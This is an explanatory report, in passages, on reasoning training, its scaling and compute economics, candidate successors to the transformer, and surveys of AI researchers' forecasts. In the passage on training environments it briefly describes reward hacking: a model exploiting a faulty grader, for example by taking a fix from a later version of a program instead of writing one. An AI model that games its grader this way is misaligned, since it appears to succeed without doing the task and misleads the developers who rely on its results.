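1. The program selects 48 mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, writing out up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before it gives a solution.
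3. An automatic grader compares each final answer with the correct one.
4. The program subtracts the average reward for the problem from the reward for each attempt.
5. The optimizer makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The grader checks only the answer and doesn't show the model how to reason. Habits such as checking a result or trying another approach become more common if they tend to lead to correct answers.

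If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chris Barber and Jean-Stanislas Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers about this kind of training for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026). Several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, a set of 16 attempts has a 28 per cent chance of including at least one success, and a set of 64 has a 73 per cent chance. Millidge thinks reasoning training started to work when it did partly because better data had made models good enough to succeed sometimes, and so counts it as partly a data breakthrough.

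### How recipes change the curve

Pre-training loss falls roughly as a power of compute, but a model cannot solve more than 100 per cent of a set of problems. Khatri and colleagues therefore describe reasoning training with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of a model's attempts that succeed after it has used an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. To reach 90 per cent of its total gain, the model needs 9 times C_mid if B = 1 and 3 times C_mid if B = 2.

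"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Many popular choices, such as the order of the problems or the way to rescale the rewards, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling. A few changed the ceiling itself. For example, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing rounding differences between the program that writes the attempts and the program that updates the weights. These differences give the same token slightly different probabilities in the two programs, and the update depends on the ratio between those probabilities.

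Compute-equivalent gain is hard to apply when two recipes have different ceilings. If the better recipe reaches 0.55, no amount of extra reinforcement learning would let the other match it, so there is no compute ratio to calculate. Just below 0.52, the weaker recipe's ceiling, the gain would be finite but huge. Khatri and colleagues also found recipes that led at small budgets and lost at large ones, so small experiments can mislead here as they can in comparisons of architectures.

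A better starting model can also matter more than a better recipe. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that a larger mixture-of-experts model in this study overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to pre-train the larger model.

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The test extrapolated only twofold and used new problems from the same collection. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that such predictions were more reliable for some mixtures of training problems and some subjects than for others.

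### Longer work at answer time

A model does about the same amount of calculation for every token it writes. If it writes more tokens before it answers, it does more calculation in total and can reread its intermediate results. Reasoning training teaches a model to use these extra tokens well, so the benefits of the training are hard to separate from the benefits of writing more.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to measure the gain from reasoning training. They used earlier GPT models to fit a curve of test scores against pre-training compute, then estimated how much compute GPT-4o, which they took to be o1's starting point, would have needed to match o1. On graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three benchmarks in science and mathematics and several pairs of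 models, the estimates centred on about 10 times, although o1 and its successors had probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they came from.

Because users can run Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended thinking, the gain from its training can be roughly separated from the gain from its longer answers. The two contributed about equally, or a factor of about 3 each if the total gain is a factor of 10. Even without extended thinking, the model produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking increased its output by another factor of 10 to 20.

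These estimates are uncertain, ranging from 1 to 100 for the Claude models. Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and they assumed that pre-training methods had not improved among the GPT models they used for the curve. That assumption makes extra compute look more useful than it was, so the true gain from reasoning could be larger.

### Why GPT-5 could use less compute than GPT-4.5

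Each main GPT model used more training compute than the one before it until GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to post-training, which was inexpensive to scale up at the time. Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so they could triple post-training compute for very little money. With the new reasoning methods, this helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

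In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With better post-training methods, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could match its overall performance, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could then spend somewhat more than $22 million to beat GPT-4.5 on useful tasks such as programming, while still using less compute than GPT-4.5 did.

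OpenAI could presumably have done even better by giving GPT-4.5 the same post-training. But reinforcement learning on a larger model is slower and more expensive, the methods needed many trial runs, and suitable training tasks were scarce. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic's models were ahead in programming. The saving applies only to the final training run. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

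The saving could not last long because, by one estimate, developers were able to increase reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training budget of $2 million reaches $200 million in eight months, and each further increase costs as much as a larger pre-training run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### How far the gains reach

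Reasoning training needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, so the largest gains should be in subjects where a program can check answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress since 2023. In three, all weighted towards mathematics and programming, reasoning models started higher than ordinary models and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A program can score these attempts too, so a checkable answer may not be enough unless developers also train for similar conditions. But the WeirdML results covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change of pace.

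Progress differs even between mathematics and programming. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the new record-holder in mathematics but placed it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Ho and Berg found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10 per cent of the benchmarks they examined, while scores on most rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning helped little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reported minimal gains in personal writing and editing from an early version of o1. But several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute. Benchmarks also tend to use questions with clear answers, so counting benchmarks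 probably overstates how general the gains are.

Developers are building training environments to try to make more kinds of work checkable. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model must produce a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a correct one. Environments for mathematics and programming came first, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026 saw rapid growth in those for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

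Each task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to make, and by one estimate developers spend about $2,400 of compute training on it. A faulty grader can waste all of that money, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. In a programming task, for example, it may find the fix in a later version of the program instead of writing it. Graders also miss some of what matters in real work. For example, programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in how easy they are to maintain.

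Developers would need far fewer environments if skills carried over easily from one kind of task to another. One supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but teach skills that transfer less well than those from other tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested transfer by training two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every other kind of task. Training the models to imitate worked solutions from a larger Qwen model often gave worse results, and the Gemma model got worse at every kind of task outside mathematics.

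These experiments briefly trained models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on one or two subjects, whereas large developers train on many subjects at once. They still show that better mathematics scores are a poor predictor of improvement in other areas.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. In mathematics, the trained models usually did better than the originals on a single attempt but solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely managed, training raised the model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

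The trained Qwen model also used fewer different methods, averaging 2.7 per question in 16 attempts, compared with 3.2 before training. Yet about one in eight of its answers used a method that the original model had not used in any of its 16 attempts at the same question. The original model may already have been able to use those methods. If it used a method once in every 100 attempts, a sample of 16 would miss it 85 per cent of the time.

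## Proposed successors to the transformer, and how they have tested

Transformers are least efficient on long texts, such as the answers reasoning models write. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. Most proposals to replace or rebuild the transformer are meant to reduce this computation.

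### When attention becomes expensive

Attention is the only part of the network that does more work per token as the text gets longer. In a standard transformer that represents each token by d numbers, a layer needs about 24d² operations to multiply a token by its weights. Attention, which compares that token with t earlier ones and mixes in their information, takes about 4dt more. The two amounts are equal when t = 6d. If d is 4,096, attention adds about 8 per cent to the other work after 2,000 tokens, equals it after about 25,000, and takes about 40 times as much after a million.

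More efficient attention therefore saves little computation when developers pre-train a model on short texts, but a lot when the model reads a large collection of code or reasons at length. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek calls the quadratic growth in computation a prohibitive bottleneck for very long texts and reasoning. A model writing an answer also has to keep data about every earlier token in memory, in what is called the cache.

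Measures of training compute don't capture most of these savings. A model that processes long documents at a tenth of the cost may still have a compute-equivalent gain of 1, which means that training it to the same performance takes just as much compute.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts reduces the other part of the computation, the multiplications by weights. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has one block that processes tokens separately. A mixture of experts replaces it with many such blocks, called experts, and a gate that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion, or 3 per cent.

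Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to compare mixtures of experts with ordinary models. They first found good learning rates for each kind, so that neither suffered from poor tuning. For the final test, they trained one model of each kind on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts had 17.5 billion parameters, of which it used 0.85 billion per token, and the ordinary model had 6.1 billion. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with less than one-seventh of the compute.

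That is well above the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for mixture-of-experts designs. Sparsity probably explains part of the difference, because Tian and colleagues found that the gain rises as the share of active experts falls. The mixture-of-experts model also needs more memory, because the chips must hold all 17.5 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the ordinary model has.

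It is less clear whether the gain depends on scale. Tian and colleagues found that it grows with training compute, but they fitted loss to a power of compute with no term for irreducible loss, which could distort a long extrapolation. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, works out when extra experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law rather than the exponents. In those cases the gain would be about the same in large and small runs.

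### Sparse attention

Attention assigns most earlier tokens a share close to zero, so a model could ignore them if it had a way to identify them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small extra network, the indexer, that computes a rough score for every earlier token. The main attention then works only on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or one token in 64 at the end of a text of 131,072 tokens.

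DeepSeek adapted this model from a finished one rather than training it from scratch. It first froze everything except the indexer, which it trained on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the shares that full attention assigned. It then switched the selection on and trained the whole network on another 944 billion tokens. The new model performed about as well as the original on standard benchmarks and in blind votes by users, and four points better on one independent test with long texts. The comparison is not quite even, because the additional training could have hidden a small loss from ignoring most of the text.

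The indexer still compares each token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Each comparison takes far less work than in the main attention, but *IndexCache* (2026) points out that in long texts the indexer accounts for a significant share of the total attention computation. DeepSeek's next design first merges the stored data of neighbouring tokens, so there are fewer entries to compare. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that V3.2 needed and 10 per cent of the cache, although it uses more parameters for each token.

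Subquadratic, a small Miami company, claims to have removed the quadratic growth in computation from the selection step too. In the model card for SubQ-1.1-Small, it reports 64.5 times fewer attention operations than full attention at a million tokens, and a score of 99.12 per cent on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tests. The first figure overstates the method's advantage over current practice, and a comparison with DeepSeek's indexer would be more informative, because developers such as DeepSeek no longer use full attention at that length.

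According to the technology site Verdict, a former OpenAI researcher thought the model was almost surely an existing open model with sparse attention added by fine-tuning. The company later conceded that it had not trained the model from scratch, which weakens its claim to have built a new class of language model. The data firm Appen tested the model and reported near-perfect retrieval at 6 and 12 million tokens. In retrieval tests, a model has to find something in a long text, which is easier than drawing a conclusion from facts scattered through it. Nobody outside the company has yet confirmed that the selection step is linear.

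### Memory of a fixed size

Linear attention drops the growing cache and keeps a table of numbers, S, that stays the same size however long the text is. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a key k, a value v and a query q. It writes to the table by adding the product of value and key, and it reads by multiplying the table by the query:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_t^T

y_t = S_t q_t

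If every key has length 1 and all the keys are at right angles to one another, a query equal to an earlier key returns exactly the value stored with that key. But if keys have 96 numbers each, at most 96 of them can be at right angles to one another. With more keys than that, some queries return a mixture of stored values.

Newer versions update the table better. DeltaNet first reads what the table already holds for a key and writes only the correction. Gated DeltaNet also lets old contents fade. State-space models such as Mamba, which grew out of the mathematics of control systems, similarly carry a state of fixed size. The LSTM did too, but the newer models' updates are simple enough for chips to process many positions of a training text at once.

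Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this blurring in *Olmo Hybrid* when they trained small models to look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. A transformer was nearly perfect. A pure Gated DeltaNet network got 83 per cent right with 64 entries and 68 per cent with 128, where guessing gives 50. On a second task, following a variable through a long series of changes, the Gated DeltaNet network stayed nearly perfect while the transformer's accuracy soon fell. A hybrid with both kinds of layer did well on both tasks. It also did well on a third task that combined them, where both pure networks got worse as the problems grew.

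### Hybrids at equal compute

Merrill and colleagues then ran the best public comparison of a hybrid with a transformer. They compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI had already trained. Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet in place of attention in three out of every four layers, and nearly everything else is the same. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer. Those figures correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2.

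After pre-training, the hybrid was better than the transformer at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but 2.5 points worse at code. After a further stage of training, it led in every main category. It also did better on long texts, scoring 76.9 on RULER at 64,000 tokens against the transformer's 70.9 when both encoded word order the same way. The hybrid's headline score of 85.0 used a different encoding, so part of that lead comes from the encoding rather than the new layers.

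To see how the gain changes with scale, Merrill and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The exponents did not differ measurably between the transformer and the hybrid. With the exponents fixed at 0.22 for both, the constant B, which governs the loss from limited data, was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. Taken alone, this difference reduces the tokens the hybrid needs by a factor of (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8. The fitted formula predicted the large hybrid's final loss to within 0.3 per cent, about a fifth of the gap between the hybrid and the transformer.

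The saving in tokens from using a hybrid grows with model size. The fitted curves imply that, to reach a fixed loss, a transformer needs about 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid of the same size at 1 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many at 7 billion and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The figures for the larger models are extrapolations. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer improved the scaling exponent, but the fits do not clearly show that hybrids improve it again. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) also found that hybrids with up to seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer beat full attention on fitted scaling curves, and that pure linear attention was weaker at retrieval.

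MiniMax, another Chinese company, used linear attention in earlier models but went back to full attention for M2. Its explanation, carried by LMSYS (2025), which publishes software for running language models, begins with the gap between benchmark results and real-world performance. A hybrid could match a transformer on the usual tests and still fail in ways those tests miss, although the long-text results for Olmo Hybrid show no sign of this. Other companies have adopted hybrids, including Nvidia with Nemotron-H and Alibaba with Qwen 3.5.

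### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some researchers think a reasoning model wastes computation by writing out its steps, because it has to compress a rich internal state into one word at a time. They want the model to repeat its internal calculation many times and put only the answer into words or symbols, an approach usually called latent reasoning.

The best-publicised recent example is BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. BDH-CQ works in three stages:

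1. It reads the examples one by one, and each changes a memory of the kind that linear attention uses. The weights stay fixed.
2. It encodes the new grid as a large set of numbers and passes them repeatedly through the same layers, which also draw on the memory.
3. It decodes the result into a grid.

BDH-CQ, with 150 million parameters, solved 118 of the 400 public puzzles (29.5 per cent) with two attempts at each. This is far below the best scores, but each puzzle took only 0.85 seconds on one Nvidia H200 chip, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in its low setting, scored 34.2 per cent at $0.04 per puzzle. A price cut in July 2026 lowered that to about $0.008, which is still 11 times the cost of BDH-CQ.

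The comparison favours BDH-CQ in two ways. First, its figure is the cost of renting a chip, while OpenAI's is a retail price that may include a profit. Second, Pathway trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style puzzles, many of them generated by programs, and it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter or answering a history question. Unlike earlier small networks for these puzzles, BDH-CQ did not train on the examples from the test puzzles, so its result is better evidence of learning from examples than theirs.

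In further tests, the model saw examples with two to four bars and could put up to five bars in order of height almost without error. It got 29 of 36 grids right with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding one eight-bar example raised the eight-bar score from 0 to 13 out of 24. Part of the failure therefore came from difficulty extending the rule, but the model also had trouble carrying it out.

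Pathway keeps the exact design secret. Two of the paper's co-authors, who work outside the company, carried out the audit that reproduced the score. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, also says he replicated the result, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. The main comparison is with general-purpose language models. A comparison with an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same puzzles, would be needed to tell whether the savings come from latent reasoning or from specialisation. Pathway plans to scale the design to 600 billion parameters, 4,000 times its present size.

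### Memory that learns during use

Zuzanna Stamirowska, Pathway's chief executive, told Lorica in an interview (*What Comes After Transformers?*, 2026) that transformers are naturally ill-suited to learning from experience. Several designs are meant to fix this with a memory that trains itself while the model is in use.

The mathematics is close to DeltaNet's. DeltaNet corrects its table by taking one step of gradient descent on the error (S k − v)², the squared difference between what the table returns for a key and what it should return. The table is in effect a very small network that learns as the model processes text. Google's Titans replaces it with a deeper network, which can store more complicated relations. That network changes its weights most when the text is surprising, and it gradually forgets. Google's Nested Learning goes further by updating some parts of a model every few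 tokens and others much more slowly.

Evidence for long-term-memory designs comes from small models. *The Post-Transformer Era*, an essay on a newsletter site, notes that researchers had demonstrated one such design only at about 1.3 billion parameters, and that nobody has worked out how a model should decide what to keep. Better recall within one long text is also weak evidence of continual learning, which would require new skills to last for months.

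### Architectures found by AI systems

There are many possible ways to manage a fixed-size memory, so researchers have begun using AI agents to search for better ones. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, ASI-Arch, which starts from DeltaNet and can consult notes on about 100 papers. In each round, a language model proposes a change and writes the code, other programs train and test the network, and another model analyses the result for use in the next round.

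ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. About 150 of these went through a second round at 340 million parameters, and the researchers called 105 of them state of the art. They trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01 per cent over 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a design by human researchers.

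Picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the gain. The five finalists averaged 0.56 points more than DeltaNet, and their lead over Mamba2 was much smaller. Their lead over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on the tests used in the search, but only 0.29 on the others. In the same table, Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, which it was supposed to improve on, and most of that deficit comes from a single yes-or-no test. If one test can move the average by half a point, a one-point lead is weak evidence that an architecture is better.

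ASI-Arch also compared designs trained on the same number of tokens, not with the same compute. It stopped a run only if it was training more than twice as slowly as the baseline. The winning designs all add paths through the network.

An October 2026 experiment controlled this better. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents based on GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering, and a budget of 80 rounds. Designs that needed more computation per token were trained on fewer tokens to keep total training compute equal, and no design could take more than 1.2 times as long as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2. The best design adds a single list of numbers to the baseline's memory table. The agents found it at 150 million parameters, and it still beat the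 baseline in every category of test at 1.3 billion. Searches without the scientific backgrounds stalled early.

### From small tests to large models

The formula C = 6ND gives the approximate compute behind each of these comparisons.

| Comparison | Training compute of the new model (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best ASI-Arch design and DeltaNet (Xu and colleagues) | 10^20 | 0.97 points higher |
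| Agents' design and Gated DeltaNet-2 (Liu and colleagues) | 8 × 10^20 | Better in every category |
| Mixture of experts and ordinary transformer (Tian and colleagues) | 5 × 10^21 | Slightly lower loss with one-seventh of the compute |
| Hybrid and transformer (Merrill and colleagues) | 2 × 10^23 | Same loss with 35 per cent fewer tokens |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. The machine-designed networks would have to keep their advantage over four or five more orders of magnitude of compute to reach that scale. Even then, they would only have beaten other forms of linear attention, because neither experiment's main comparison is with a transformer. A lead at small scale can grow or shrink at larger scale, as Muon's may. Such a lead is a reason to run a bigger test, but few designs get one because bigger tests are expensive.

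Hardware also makes it harder for new designs to compete with the transformer. Sakana AI notes that current chips suit dense calculations, in which every number is used. A design that skips most of the calculations may not save much time until someone writes special software for it, and developers have spent years writing such software for the transformer.

### Absorbed into the transformer

None of these designs has replaced the transformer, but the transformer has changed a good deal. *DeepSeek-V4* combines a mixture of experts, sparse attention and the Muon optimizer, and still describes its architecture as a transformer. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), takes these changes further, with a mixture of experts in all 40 layers and a newer form of compressed sparse attention in all but the first two.

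Developers can adopt such changes one at a time and reverse them if they fail. DeepSeek added its indexer to a finished model, and MiniMax could return to full attention in its next one. A design that changes how the whole network computes can't be adopted in parts, so a developer has to risk a full training run on it. Developers are therefore more likely to add new ideas to the transformer than to replace it, even if a better architecture exists.

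Hybrids are harder to classify. Olmo Hybrid keeps the general layout of a transformer but uses attention in only a quarter of its layers. Its results suggest that a model needs some attention for accurate recall, but only a little.

### The Frankle–Rush bet

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will, and Rush took the other side. Rush created the code repository for the bet's website on 2 March 2022, according to *transformers-bet*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software.

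Forecasters have leaned towards Frankle's side of the bet. On Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), 19 people put the chance at 98 per cent in October 2025. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, stood at 64 per cent in April 2026. One trader there had given up a bet on Rush's side because he expected researchers to turn from new architectures to reinforcement learning.

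With three months left, Frankle is very likely to win the bet. Live Science still described the models behind Claude and ChatGPT as transformers in its report on BDH-CQ, and DeepSeek describes its own models the same way. The main uncertainty is what counts as "transformer-like". Leading developers publish few details of their networks, and if one of those networks turned out to use attention in only a quarter of its layers, the two men would have to agree on whether it qualified.

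## What surveys of AI researchers expected

The Frankle–Rush bet and the markets around it reflect the views of people who chose to take part. A survey can collect forecasts from many more researchers, including those who would never bet on their own field. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys, asking published AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016.

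### Four rounds of one survey

For its surveys, AI Impacts emails people who have recently published in leading venues. The first two rounds drew on two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the last two on five conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the 2023 round. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. In that round, 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed those invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

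| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even chance that machines can take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | about 700 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for "every task" barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The group's forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the sample was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Few researchers seem to have anticipated the acceleration before the public did.

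AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. Each respondent gets four tasks at random. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for a task to have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the chance that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

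To combine the answers, the researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. For example, the plain median answer to the "every task" question in 2016 was 40 years, or 2056, while the averaged curves gave 2061.

### How much credit goes to algorithms

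One set of questions asks directly what drives progress. Respondents imagine that some input had grown only half as much over the past decade, and estimate how much less AI capabilities would have advanced. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives these medians, each from about 60 to 70 people:

| Change over the past decade | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
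| Computing costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 40% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% |

These answers cannot be shares of a whole. If algorithms, hardware and data each contributed separately to progress, halving all three would reduce it by 50 per cent, but the three median answers add up to 140 per cent. The respondents may have thought the inputs depend on one another, so that a shortage of any one holds back the rest. The retraining experiments give some support to that view, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Alternatively, many people may have misread the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues received suspiciously many answers of exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

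The ranking also changed. In 2016 algorithms and hardware tied for first place. In 2023 respondents ranked cheaper computing first, and thought that slower progress in algorithms would have reduced AI progress about as little as less researcher effort, the lowest of the five inputs. Developers spent the years between scaling up a single architecture, which may explain the change. Still, the 2023 answers for the five inputs were fairly close together, and opinions on each ranged widely. The answers show what researchers believed about algorithmic progress, but they are much weaker evidence of its size than the measurements from published models.

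In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, a question AI Impacts does not ask. About three-quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely. That view is compatible with expecting human-level AI by the 2040s, if new methods arrive in time. The answer also depends on whether a respondent counted reasoning training, which was still new, as a current approach.

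### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Levermore (2023) checked the 32 narrow tasks from the first round against what AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because "feasible" means achievable within a year, he looked at what respondents had expected after five and a half years. He used only the answers that gave years for fixed probabilities.

He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been done, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 15. The respondents' median forecasts implied that about 9 would be done by then. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 that answering 50 per cent every time would have scored.

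Levermore then shifted every forecast date to see whether more or less optimism would have helped:

| Forecast dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| As given | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

He concluded that the experts had done fairly well, and that people should trust their remaining forecasts slightly more. The score is less impressive given that someone who knew that 10 of the 32 tasks would succeed, but not which ones, could also have scored 0.21 by giving each task a 31 per cent chance.

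Levermore did find a sign that the experts could tell easy tasks from hard ones. When he randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. But he shuffled them only once, and his table implies an average score of about 0.27 across all possible shuffles, which the experts beat by a smaller margin.

His rounding makes all these comparisons rough. If the experts gave a task a 10 per cent chance by year 3 and 50 per cent by year 10, he counted it as 10 per cent at year 5.5, although they presumably meant something higher. Rounded this way, the forecasts and results were:

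| Rounded forecast | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent or less | 24 | 6 |
| 50 per cent | 7 | 3 |
| 90 per cent | 1 | 1 |

Six of the ten successes were tasks the experts had thought unlikely to be achieved by then. Levermore's own rough estimates gave those 24 tasks an average chance of about 17 per cent, and a quarter of them succeeded. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be luck.

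Rounding also affects the test with shifted dates. When all the dates are moved 1.5 times later, five of the ten successful tasks have less than a 10 per cent chance at the deadline, which his method apparently treats as zero. If those tasks were given 10 per cent instead, the later dates would score about 0.24, so the evidence that the experts were not too optimistic overall is weak.

Levermore lists other reasons for caution. Laboratories may have achieved more than they disclosed, and a task can be feasible without anyone having done it, so his count of 10 is probably too low. StarCraft may be such a case. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 per cent of human players in 2019, but the question required it to play from video, which it did not do, and DeepMind moved on to other problems. Several verdicts were judgement calls. Levermore also doubts that accuracy over six years is a good guide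 to accuracy over forty.

Levermore judged that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. These errors roughly cancelled in the total of 10 against 9. The errors in each area are the most useful finding for judging new methods, because a forecaster could have been right about the overall pace while badly underestimating what language models would do.

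### Results since 2023

AI systems have since done several of the tasks Levermore marked as unmet. A month after his assessment, OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it had earned the top grade on the AP US History exam, an American school test with essay questions. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The best human entrant scored 90, though the model could use far more computation than a student can in six hours. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for when AI would match the best Putnam entrants was 2051.

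| Task | 2016 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Done by February 2023 |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video | 2021 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | Probably done in March 2023 |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2026 | Done by February 2023 |
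| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a typical person | 2026 | Done by February 2023 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | Done in 2025, by DeepSeek's account |
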